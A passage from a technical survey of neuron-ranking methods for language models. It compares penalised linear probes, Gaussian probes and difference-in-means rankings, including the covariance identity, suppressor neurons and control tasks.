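$$\text{Elastic net:}\quad \mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 \sum_n |\theta_n| + \lambda_2 \sum_n \theta_n^2.$$

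The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty, and the researcher has to choose them.

Lasso removes neurons because its penalty rises at the same rate however small a weight is. A neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if using it lowers the rest of the loss by more than $\lambda_1$ per unit of weight. The Ridge penalty is nearly flat close to zero, so it barely penalizes small weights, and hardly any become exactly zero.

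The two penalties also differ in how they distribute weight among neurons with nearly identical activations. Suppose neurons E and F have identical activations and their weights must total 4. The sum of absolute values is 4 whether E has all the weight or the two share it. The sum of squares is 16 if E has all the weight but only 8 if each has a weight of 2, so Ridge divides the weight evenly. If E is slightly more informative than F, Lasso gives E all the weight, while Ridge still gives them similar weights.

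A Lasso ranking puts E near the top and omits F, although F is almost as good. A Ridge ranking includes both but places them lower because they share the weight. With ten copies instead of two, each has a weight of 0.4, and a less informative neuron with no copies can rank above all ten. The elastic net is a compromise between the two methods. Its squared term shares weight among correlated neurons, and its absolute term removes neurons that contribute little. Fan and colleagues associate Lasso with focused neurons and Ridge with group neurons.

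### The sentiment neuron

The best-known neuron found with a penalised classifier tracks whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They recorded the network's final state on labelled reviews and trained a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty to predict sentiment from these states.

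A single unit stood out in the weights. On the IMDB film reviews, its values fell into two clearly separated clusters, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text produced mostly reviews of the matching sentiment, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

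Fan and colleagues credit the Lasso ranking to a 2019 paper by Radford and colleagues, but their description fits this 2017 paper, so the date is probably a mistake. They also write that Radford and colleagues used the penalty to force the classifier to pick out a few specialised neurons. According to the 2017 paper, however, Radford and colleagues used the Lasso penalty for a more practical reason: it worked better than Ridge when there were few labelled examples. They only later took this as a clue that most units were irrelevant to sentiment and looked for the ones that mattered.

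The sentiment neuron is weak evidence that a classifier is needed, although it is often used to illustrate what one can find. Its activations form two well-separated clusters, which give it a large difference in means and a high average precision, so a corpus method would very probably have found it too.

### Linguistic correlation analysis

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a general method for ranking neurons, called linguistic correlation analysis (LCA). They run the language model on labelled sentences and record every neuron's activation for every word. They then train a logistic regression with the elastic net penalty to predict the labels from these activations, and use its weights to rank the neurons.

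For one label the ranking is simply the neurons sorted by absolute weight. For a whole set of labels, such as the parts of speech, the ranking has to combine one list per label:

1. Start with a small percentage $p$. For each label, take the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they account for $p$% of that label's total absolute weight.
2. Pool the neurons taken for all the labels, and append any that are not yet in the ranking.
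3. Increase $p$ and repeat until it reaches 100%.

A neuron that is very important to even one label therefore enters the ranking early.

Antverg and Belinkov object that this procedure gives every label an equal quota of neurons. In their example, label A has ten important neurons and label B has two. The first ten places go to five neurons for A and five for B, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. The published procedure works slightly differently, because it fixes each label's share of weight rather than its number of neurons. If A's weight is spread evenly over ten neurons and B's over two, then taking 50% of each label's weight selects five neurons for A and one for B. Antverg and Belinkov say they observed the equal quota, so their objection may apply to the released code. The published procedure still takes the same share of weight from a label that the classifier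 can barely predict as from one that it predicts well.

They fix this by averaging each neuron's absolute weights over all the labels and sorting by the average. They report that this gave better results in early experiments and suits large label sets. But it favours neurons that are moderately useful for every label over specialised ones. With 44 labels, for example, a neuron with a weight of 5 for one label and 0 for the rest averages 0.11, so it ranks below a neuron with a weight of 0.2 for every label. Neither problem arises for a single concept, because there is only one list of weights.

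### The original experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks, before transformers became standard. They trained translation models between English and French and from German to English, and trained language models on the source-language side of the same text. The translation encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 2,000 neurons. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, morphological tagging and semantic tagging, which labels categories of meaning such as locations or months. For most tasks, they trained the classifier on 20,000 sentences and tested it on 4,000, all labeled by automatic taggers.

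They chose the penalties by trying a grid of values on English part-of-speech tagging. With no penalty, the classifier was 94.0% accurate. They settled on $10^{-5}$ for both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which lowered accuracy to 93.4%. Raising $\lambda_1$ to $10^{-3}$ lowered it to 82.8%, while raising $\lambda_2$ to the same value made little difference.

Most of the classifiers beat a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, but often by a small margin. For English parts of speech, the classifier on the translation encoder reached 93.5% and the baseline 91.6%. Dalvi and colleagues mention one exception, French parts of speech in the language model, but their results include another. On French morphology, the classifier on the translation encoder reached 88.0% and the baseline 89.5%. The weights of a classifier that does worse than this baseline are a doubtful guide to which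 neurons encode morphology.

To check the rankings, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of neurons and set the rest to zero in the trained classifier. They also retrained the classifier from scratch on the same 10%. For the translation encoder, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | All neurons | Top 10%, others zeroed | Bottom 10%, others zeroed | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
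|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French part of speech | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |

The large gaps without retraining are weak evidence, because the top neurons are by definition those with the largest weights. Zeroing everything else in the same classifier leaves most of each sum in place, while keeping only the bottom neurons removes nearly all of it. Comparing retrained classifiers is fairer. The top neurons still do better on every task, but classifiers retrained on the bottom 10% tag four out of five English words correctly. Information about parts of speech is therefore spread over much of the encoder, with more of it in the neurons that the method ranks highly.

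Looking at individual neurons gave more direct support. The ten words that most strongly activated one neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". Another neuron responded strongly to negations such as "no", "nothing" and "neither", but also to "appeal". The rankings for related labels also overlapped sensibly. All forms of adjectives shared some neurons, while comparatives and superlatives had a few of their own.

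Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many neurons it took to reach 25% of a label's total weight, which was several dozen for nouns and a couple for months. A stronger Lasso penalty concentrates the weight on fewer neurons even if the language model is unchanged, so the comparison between nouns and months is more informative than either count.

### How many neurons are enough?

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to four pretrained models. They trained one classifier on all the layers of a model together. BERT and XLNet, transformers of the same size, have 9,984 neurons each. ELMo, a recurrent network, has 3,072, and its transformer version, T-ELMo, has 7,168.

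Choosing penalties by hand had proved slow and error-prone, so they automated it. For each pair of values they trained a classifier, ranked the neurons, and computed

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l).$$

$A_t$ is the classifier's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20% of neurons, and $A_b$ is its accuracy with only the bottom 20%. $A_z$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without penalties, and $A_l$ is the accuracy of one trained with the penalties being tested. The search picks the pair with the highest $S$. A high $S$ means that the top neurons give much higher accuracy than the bottom ones and that the penalties reduce overall accuracy only a little.

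Durrani and colleagues present the gap between top and bottom neurons as evidence that the rankings are correct. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the top 20% of neurons gave 90.2% accuracy, a random 20% gave 28.5% and the bottom 20% gave 16.9%. They had selected the penalties to make the gap between top and bottom large, so its size is not independent evidence. The comparison with random neurons is more useful, but it gives weaker support for the rankings on harder tasks. For CCG supertagging, in which each word gets one of 1,272 labels describing its syntactic role, BERT's top 20% reached 75.1% and a random 20% reached 71.1%.

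Their main result is the number of neurons a task needs. They took the top neurons from the ranking, retrained the classifier on them, and added another 1% of the neurons at each step until accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that with all neurons.

| Task | Labels | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
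| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase chunking | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Tasks that depend mainly on the word itself needed fewer neurons than tasks that depend on the structure of the sentence. The number of labels doesn't explain this, since chunking has the fewest labels but needed more neurons than either kind of word tagging. The neuron counts are upper limits, because a better ranking might reach the same accuracy with fewer neurons. Each count also covers a whole set of labels, so 400 neurons for 44 parts of speech is about nine per label.

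Part-of-speech tagging needed the same total number of neurons in BERT and XLNet, but each label used far fewer neurons in XLNet, so XLNet's neurons were more exclusive to particular labels. The search had chosen the same penalties for both models on this task, so a difference in penalties can't explain the result.

Durrani and colleagues argue that a single classifier over all layers also locates information more precisely than a separate classifier for each layer. Earlier work with separate classifiers had found that layer 1 of T-ELMo was the best for parts of speech, but layers 2 and 3 were almost as good. In the single classifier, most of the top neurons came from layer 1. This result may overstate the difference between the layers, because if three layers contain nearly the same information, a Lasso penalty concentrates the weight on whichever is slightly better, as it did with neurons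 E and F.

### The Gaussian classifier

Ranking by weight is a shortcut. What researchers would like to know is how well a given set of neurons predicts the concept, and the direct way to find out is to train a classifier on that set and test it. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, state the goal as finding the set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons that maximises

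$$\sum_{w} \log P_{\theta_S}(v_w \mid h_S(w)),$$

where $v_w$ is the correct value for word $w$, such as "past", $h_S(w)$ is the vector of activations of the neurons in $S$, and the sum runs over words that the classifier did not see in training. The parameters $\theta_S$ have a subscript because each set of neurons normally needs its own trained classifier.

Trying every set is impossible, so they search greedily, adding one neuron at a time. Even this takes a lot of computation if each step requires retraining. They estimate that selecting 50 of BERT's 768 neurons for one attribute would require training around 38,400 classifiers. Antverg and Belinkov say that a full greedy ranking with a linear classifier requires 768! retrainings, but that is the number of possible orderings. A greedy search needs 768 + 767 + … + 1, or about 295,000, which is still impractical.

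Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by using a classifier based on the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. For each value $v$ of an attribute they fit a Gaussian to the activation vectors of the words with that value:

$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v).$$

The vector $\mu_v$ contains each neuron's average activation. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ contains each neuron's variance and, for each pair of neurons, a number that is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if one rises as the other falls. To classify a word, Bayes' rule combines these densities with the frequency $p(v)$ of each value:

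$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'} p(h \mid v')\,p(v')}.$$

Any subset of the variables in a multivariate Gaussian is also Gaussian, with the same means, variances and covariances. The classifier for neurons 3, 40 and 512 therefore uses only those three entries of $\mu_v$ and the corresponding rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$. Fitting $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ once gives a classifier for every possible set of neurons.

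The toy example shows how the covariances help. D has the same mean and variance with and without the concept, so it is useless on its own. But the covariance matrix shows that A and D rise and fall together. Given D's activation, A's expected value is D + 1 when the concept is present and D when it is absent. If A and D were the only neurons, the greedy search would pick A and then D.

With 768 neurons, each value of an attribute requires estimating nearly 300,000 variances and covariances, but a rare value may have only a few hundred examples. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a prior, which pulls the estimates towards a covariance matrix with no correlations between neurons and keeps the fitted distribution usable when there are fewer examples than neurons.

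They tested the classifier on morphological attributes such as tense, number, gender, case, person and animacy in 36 languages from the Universal Dependencies treebanks. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older model that assigns each word one fixed vector. They fitted the classifier on one part of each treebank, used a second part to select 50 neurons for each attribute, and evaluated the selection on a third.

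Their main measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about an attribute's value that the neurons remove, estimated from the classifier's predictions. It is 0 if the neurons give the classifier no information about the value and 1 if they determine it. They prefer this measure to accuracy, which can mislead when one value is very common. For Latin, their classifier was right about 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the fraction was close to zero.

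Adding neurons brought little improvement beyond roughly 35 for BERT and 10 for fastText. With just two neurons, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice as much as BERT, but by 50 neurons the gap had shrunk to 0.053. Some attributes were concentrated in a few neurons even in BERT, where two neurons largely separate the English past tense from the present. Using the whole vector instead of 50 neurons brought little or no gain in accuracy.

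### Neurons that are not normally distributed

The method assumes that the activations within each class follow a normal distribution, but some do not. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe a pair of fastText dimensions that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but whose joint distribution is not normal. Their classifier did not select the pair, and they found it only by fitting a distribution that allows for more extreme values.

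Poor fit also makes the classifier worse as it receives more neurons. Adding neurons to a set cannot reduce the information it contains, but the estimates for grammatical case in several languages started to fall after a certain number of neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the best result so far at each size, so their curves flatten where the raw estimates would drop. The figure of 35 neurons may therefore partly reflect the point at which the Gaussian classifier can't make use of more neurons, as well as the point at which more neurons from BERT add no information. The agreement with accuracy on the full vector doesn't rule this out, because that accuracy comes from the same classifier.

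Antverg and Belinkov saw the same weakness in multilingual BERT. For some combinations of language, attribute and layer, the Gaussian classifier did worse than always guessing the most common value. An informative neuron that the classifier models badly doesn't improve the predictions, so the greedy search wrongly leaves it out of the ranking.

Greedy search can miss neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose neurons G and H each output 0 or 1, and the concept is present exactly when their outputs are equal. Each neuron averages 0.5 whether or not the concept is present, so neither is informative alone. A Gaussian classifier with both neurons can separate the classes, because their covariance is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. But greedy search finds the pair only by luck, because adding either neuron improves nothing until the other is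 in the set. A linear classifier cannot separate the classes even with both neurons, because no weighted sum of their outputs distinguishes equal from unequal.

These limits fit a pattern in Antverg and Belinkov's results. A linear classifier trained on small sets of neurons was more accurate with neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with neurons from its own ranking. With larger sets, its own ranking worked better. The Gaussian method's greedy search examines every neuron in its first step, but later steps examine a rapidly shrinking share of the possible sets, so the search has more chances to miss the best set.

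### Concepts that no single neuron shows

The strongest argument for training a classifier is that a concept may be present in a layer without being detectable in any single neuron. The concept could correspond to a direction that combines all the coordinates of the layer's output.

A researcher who looks at neurons only one at a time could easily conclude that a layer does not contain a concept when it does. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and a concept shifts the activation vector by 4 along a direction to which every neuron contributes equally. Each neuron's average then moves by only $4/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.14. If half the words express the concept, a threshold on the best single neuron would classify 53% of words correctly, barely better than guessing, while the best weighted sum of all 768 neurons would classify 98%.

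The same example shows a limit of using a classifier to rank neurons. Every neuron contributes equally, so an ideal classifier gives them all the same weight, and any ordering of them is arbitrary. The classifier still correctly shows that the layer contains the concept and that the information is spread across many neurons. Its ranking is most valuable when a concept depends on a moderate number of neurons and some of them, like D, help only in combination with others.

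It is less clear how common such neurons are in practice. The results for BERT suggest they may be common, since two neurons are rarely enough and predictions keep improving up to about 35 neurons. But each of those additional neurons could be somewhat informative alone, in which case a corpus method would list many of them too. None of these experiments measures how many neurons are like D, which improves the prediction despite having no association with the concept by itself. The argument for joint models therefore rests more on mathematical possibility than on measured cases, and some concepts are concentrated in one place, as with the sentiment neuron.

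### What a classifier costs

A classifier requires estimating many more values from the labelled text than a difference in means, which needs only two averages per neuron. A linear classifier on all of BERT's layers has about 440,000 weights for 44 parts of speech. For the CCG supertags it has 12.7 million, which Durrani and colleagues fitted on about 39,000 sentences. The penalties make this feasible and can considerably reduce the data needed when few neurons matter. Radford and colleagues needed only about a dozen labelled examples to match some fully trained systems on one sentiment benchmark.

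The penalties then need tuning. Durrani and colleagues report that recording the activations, searching for the penalties and finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons took 12 hours on average, ranging from 3 hours for ELMo on part-of-speech tagging to 18 for BERT on CCG. The best penalties also differed between tasks. For BERT, the best $\lambda_1$ was 0.001 for parts of speech and 0.00001 for CCG. Comparing how concentrated the weights are on these two tasks therefore means comparing classifiers trained with a 100-fold difference in the penalty that encourages concentration.

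More fundamentally, weights may not measure importance. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that rankings by weight are sensitive to correlations between neurons, to the neurons' variance and to the penalty. The example of E and F shows the effect of correlation and penalty. Variance matters because a neuron whose activations are half as large needs twice the weight to have the same effect on the classifier, so it rises in an unpenalised ranking. Its difference in means would fall by half, which would move it down a corpus ranking. With a penalty, the change in ranking is harder to predict because larger weights are penalised more. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training removes the dependence on variance, but not the dependence on correlations between neurons.

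The remaining problem is serious in BERT because many of its neurons are near-copies, so small changes in the text can decide which of them the classifier uses. When Antverg and Belinkov compared lists for the same attribute in different languages, the Gaussian rankings had almost no neurons in common. The languages may use different neurons, but the greedy search would also produce this result if they shared the same groups of near-copies. Once the search has chosen one neuron from a group, the others add little, so it moves on, and the neuron it chooses can differ between treebanks.

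Judging neurons by performance instead of weight avoids some of these faults. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) calls weight size only a proxy for a neuron's importance and adopts the performance-based goal of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. It also says that retraining a classifier for every combination of neurons would give the tightest estimate of the information they carry but is not feasible. Every practical method therefore estimates how informative a set of neurons is using a classifier that was not fitted to that set alone, so a neuron can rank low because the classifier handles it badly.

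## When the two families must agree and when they cannot

A corpus score measures a neuron on its own, while a classifier's weight measures what the neuron adds to the others. How far the two rankings diverge depends on how the neurons' activations vary together. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, gives the exact relationship in the idealised case where the activations in each class follow a normal distribution and the two classes differ only in their averages.

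### The covariance identity

Let $x$ be the vector of activations for a word, and let $d$ contain each neuron's average on the concept minus its average on the contrast set. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix within a class, the same for both classes. The logarithm of a normal density contains the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the class average. Subtracting one class's log density from the other's cancels the part that is quadratic in $x$, because both classes have the same $S$. By Bayes' rule, what remains is

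$$\log\frac{P(C \mid x)}{P(\hat{C} \mid x)} = b + w^\top x, \qquad w = S^{-1}d.$$

Logistic regression has the same form, so with enough text and no penalty it converges to these weights. Probeless ranks neurons by the size of their entries in $d$, and a linear classifier ranks them by the size of their entries in $w$. The two rankings must match if the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because $S^{-1}$ then only multiplies $d$ by a constant, but they can differ otherwise.

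Applying the identity to neuron rankings is an inference from this standard result, but neuroimaging researchers have drawn the same contrast. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. They distinguish forward models, which describe how a condition changes each measurement, from backward models, which recover the condition from all the measurements. In this sense, Probeless is a forward model and a linear probe is a backward model.

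Written out for a single neuron $n$, the identity shows what a weight measures:

$$w_n = \frac{d_n - \hat{d}_n}{v_n}.$$

Here $\hat{d}_n$ is the difference one would predict for neuron $n$ from the differences of all the other neurons, given how they vary together within a class. The denominator $v_n$ is the part of the neuron's variance that the others leave unexplained. A weight is therefore large if the neuron's response to the concept departs from what the other neurons predict, even if the response itself is zero. For two neurons with unit variance and correlation $r$, the weights are

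$$w_1 = \frac{d_1 - r\,d_2}{1 - r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{d_2 - r\,d_1}{1 - r^2}.$$

### A neuron that responds but gets no weight

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the mean differences are 1 and 0.8. The classifier then gives the neurons weights of 1 and 0, while Probeless ranks the second just behind the first. Within a class, the second neuron tends to rise by 0.8 when the first rises by 1. The concept raises the two by these same amounts, so its effect on the second neuron is fully predictable from its effect on the first. If half the words express the concept, a classifier using only the first neuron labels 69% of words correctly, one using only the second 66%, and one using both 69%.

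The weight doesn't even grow steadily with the response. The table keeps the correlation at 0.8 and the first neuron's mean difference at 1, and varies only the second neuron's mean difference:

| Mean difference of second neuron | Weight of second neuron | Weight of first neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

As the second neuron becomes more responsive, its weight shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign. At 0.5, the neuron is more active on the concept, but its weight is negative. So the sign of a weight can't be used to determine whether a neuron's activation rises or falls on the concept.

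### A neuron that gets a large weight without responding

If the correlation is 0.9 and the mean differences are 1 and 0, the weights are about 5.3 and −4.7. The classifier therefore ranks the second neuron just behind the first, even though the second neuron's activation is unrelated to the concept. Subtracting it removes most of the noise from the first neuron and raises accuracy from 69% to 87%. The toy neurons A and D were an extreme case of this, with perfect correlation.

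Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model that predicts the disease has to adjust for age and therefore gives it a weight, even though age is unrelated to the disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formula for two variables when only the first responds. If the variables have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights satisfy $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$. The paper also shows that measuring importance by performance doesn't avoid the problem. Shuffling the second variable's values makes the classifier worse, so a ranking by performance will list suppressors too.

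In an example by Haufe and colleagues, the unresponsive channel gets twice the weight of the responsive one. Much of this difference comes from scale, since the unresponsive channel's standard deviation is only 0.39, compared with 1.01 for the other. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation would lower the ratio of the weights from 2 to 0.77, which matches the size of the correlation between the channels (about −0.77). With just two neurons on the same scale, one that doesn't respond to the concept can never get a larger weight than one that does.

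With three neurons, the classifier can give the smallest absolute weight to the only neuron that responds to the concept. Suppose all three have unit variance and only neuron 1 responds to the concept, with a mean difference of 1. Most of neuron 1's noise comes from an unrelated property of the text. Neuron 2 tracks that property but also has its own noise, and neuron 3 consists entirely of neuron 2's noise. If the correlations are 0.45 between neurons 1 and 2, 0.866 between 2 and 3, and 0 between 1 and 3, the weights are about 5.3, −9.5 and 8.2. The classifier uses neuron 3 to remove noise from neuron 2, and neuron 2 to remove noise from neuron 1.

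### A neuron measured in different units

Suppose two uncorrelated neurons each have unit variance and a mean difference of 1, so both methods rank them equally. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 10 raises its mean difference to 10 and its variance to 100, so its classifier weight falls to 10/100, or 0.1. Probeless now scores the first neuron ten times higher than the second, while the classifier gives it a tenth of the second's weight, even though the classifier's predictions have not changed.

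*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that the inverse relation between scale and weight holds for unpenalised logistic regression on any data, not just normally distributed data. Multiplying one neuron's activations by $\gamma$ divides its best weight by $\gamma$ and leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

Standardising removes this kind of disagreement. Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation $\sigma$ turns its mean difference into $d/\sigma$ and multiplies its weight by $\sigma$. An uncorrelated neuron's weight was $d/\sigma^2$, so it also becomes $d/\sigma$, and the two rankings match again. Researchers usually compute the standard deviation over all words rather than within each class, which changes the values but not the order. Average precision doesn't need standardising because, under the same assumptions, it depends only on $d/\sigma$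 and on how common the concept is. For neurons that are more active on the concept, it therefore gives the same ranking as the standardised difference in means.

In practice, scale matters most for rankings that cover several layers. Sajjad and colleagues report that the variance of neurons differs greatly from layer to layer, and recommend standardising activations before training any probe. Without standardising, Probeless tends to favour layers with large activations, while an unpenalised classifier tends to favour layers with small ones. Standardising does not affect the first two cases, where the variances were already 1.

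### What the penalties change

The weights $S^{-1}d$ also minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}w^\top S w - d^\top w$, so adding a penalty to this expression shows its effect. A Ridge penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sum_n w_n^2$ gives

$$w = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}d,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The classifier behaves as if every neuron had independent extra noise of variance $\lambda$, an equivalence that *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) also notes. Extra noise makes the correlations weaker, so cancelling one neuron's noise with another becomes less worthwhile. A Lasso penalty of $\lambda\sum_n |w_n|$ has no such formula, but for two neurons the weights are easy to work out:

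| Method | Correlation 0.8, $d = (1, 0.8)$ | Correlation 0.9, $d = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1, 0 | 5.26, −4.74 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.63, −0.28 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.086, 0.066 | 0.092, −0.007 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| Difference in means | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

Ridge returns the redundant neuron to the list and moves the suppressor lower. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the mean differences. Lasso leaves out the redundant neuron at every $\lambda$ and drops the suppressor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.47.

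These limits hold for logistic regression even if the activations are not normally distributed. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight is proportional to that neuron's mean difference. A very strong Ridge penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so it reproduces the Probeless ranking. Gradually relaxing a Lasso penalty strong enough to remove every neuron first brings back the neuron at the top of the Probeless ranking. Some agreement between the families is therefore guaranteed, and it grows with the strength of the penalty.

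Penalties also complicate the effect of scale, because a neuron with large activations needs only a small weight, which is penalised less. In the example of the two uncorrelated neurons, the rescaled neuron ranks last without a penalty, ties with the other at a Ridge penalty of $\lambda = 10$, and ranks first beyond that. Two researchers who use different penalties on unstandardised activations can therefore rank the same model's neurons in opposite orders.

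### Evidence from trained networks

Since $w = S^{-1}d$, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix $S$ gives back the mean differences. Haufe and colleagues recommend this conversion for interpreting a linear classifier and call the result its activation pattern.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how far apart these quantities are in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), they recorded the models' hidden states during step-by-step reasoning. They labelled each state by whether copying it into a direct-answer run leads to the right answer, and trained Ridge-penalised probes to predict the label. Across 150 probes, the pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for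 Qwen.

Differences in scale between neurons, as well as correlations, could explain these low values. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised the activations for training but converted the weights back to the original units before comparing them. In those units, a neuron with a large scale has a large mean difference and a small weight, which would lower the cosine even if the neurons were uncorrelated. The 0.99 value is also easier to reach in original units, because a few neurons with large activations can dominate both vectors. A comparison in standardised units would separate the effect of correlation from that of scale.

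They also retrained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The weights of the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, while the mean differences stayed at 0.99. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate questions would probably agree less.

The identity accounts for this instability. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and both have a true mean difference of 1, each should get a weight of about 0.5. With 100 words in each class, ordinary sampling error can make the measured differences 1.01 and 0.99, which changes the weights to 1.5 and −0.5. Nearly identical neurons are common in BERT, and Fan and colleagues found that neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, so weights there should be especially unreliable.

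Pahde and colleagues compared the two approaches in image networks, where they could control the concept. For example, they pasted a timestamp into pictures of skin lesions and treated the resulting change in activations as the concept's true direction. In every convolutional layer of one network, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the difference in means was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were, though the classifier separated the two sets of images better. The neurons with the largest entries in the mean difference responded to the timestamp, while the classifier's top neurons responded partly to other things. Standardising narrowed the gap but did not close it. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because the direction they treated as true is itself a difference in activations.

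### Where the assumptions fail

Real classes rarely have equal covariances. If the contrast set is every other word in the corpus, it mixes nouns, punctuation and much else, and the neurons won't vary together on it as they do on past-tense verbs. $S$ then has to be an average of the two classes' covariances. The weights $S^{-1}d$ still give the weighted sum with the largest gap between the class averages relative to the average spread within classes, whether or not the distributions are normal. But they no longer give the best possible classifier, and logistic regression may produce different weights.

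Neither Probeless nor a linear classifier can detect information that lies entirely in the covariances, as with neurons G and H, so both methods would give the same wrong result for that pair.

### Which ranking for which purpose

Haufe and colleagues say the choice between a forward and a backward model depends on the task. A surgeon who needs to know which tissue is involved in a brain function should use a forward model, because a classifier's weights could point to uninvolved tissue and miss tissue that matters. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to decode the signal accurately, so a backward model, such as a classifier, suits it better.

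A researcher who wants to list every neuron that responds to the past tense can use the standardised difference in means, which includes redundant neurons and excludes suppressors. Classifier weights can't replace it, because according to Haufe and colleagues, nonzero weights on two channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

A researcher who wants a few neurons that suffice to predict the past tense should judge them jointly, but sorting by weight is risky because each weight is fitted with all the other neurons available. In the example with three neurons, the two largest weights belong to neurons that don't respond to the concept, and a classifier trained on those two alone would do no better than guessing. Adding neurons one at a time, as the Gaussian method does, would pick neuron 1, then 2, then 3, with accuracies of 69%, 71% and 87%. This may partly explain why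 Antverg and Belinkov's linear classifier did better on small sets of neurons from the Gaussian ranking than on those from its own ranking.

Computing both scores on the same standardised activations takes little compute, and the cases where they disagree are informative. A neuron with a large mean difference and a weight near zero probably duplicates other neurons. A neuron with a large weight and no mean difference is probably cancelling noise, although its weight may also come from sampling error when there is little text and many neurons are near-copies of each other. Retraining the classifier on a different part of the corpus helps to distinguish noise cancellation from sampling error, because a weight that comes from sampling error is unlikely to reappear.

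## Whether a classifier's accuracy shows that a ranking is good

Researchers usually evaluate a ranking by training a probe on its top $k$ neurons and measuring how often the probe predicts the concept correctly on new text. They treat high accuracy as evidence that the ranking is good, but accuracy also depends on the probe. The probe may learn to recognise individual words instead of the concept, and one kind of probe may be more accurate than another on the same neurons.

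### Control tasks and selectivity

The word "the" is always a determiner. A probe that recognises "the" from a language model's activations can therefore tag it correctly even if the model doesn't represent determiners as a class. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can learn labels word by word.

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every distinct word in the corpus a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw the label from the 45 real tags, using each tag's usual frequency, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition and "ran" a number. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy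 on the control task.

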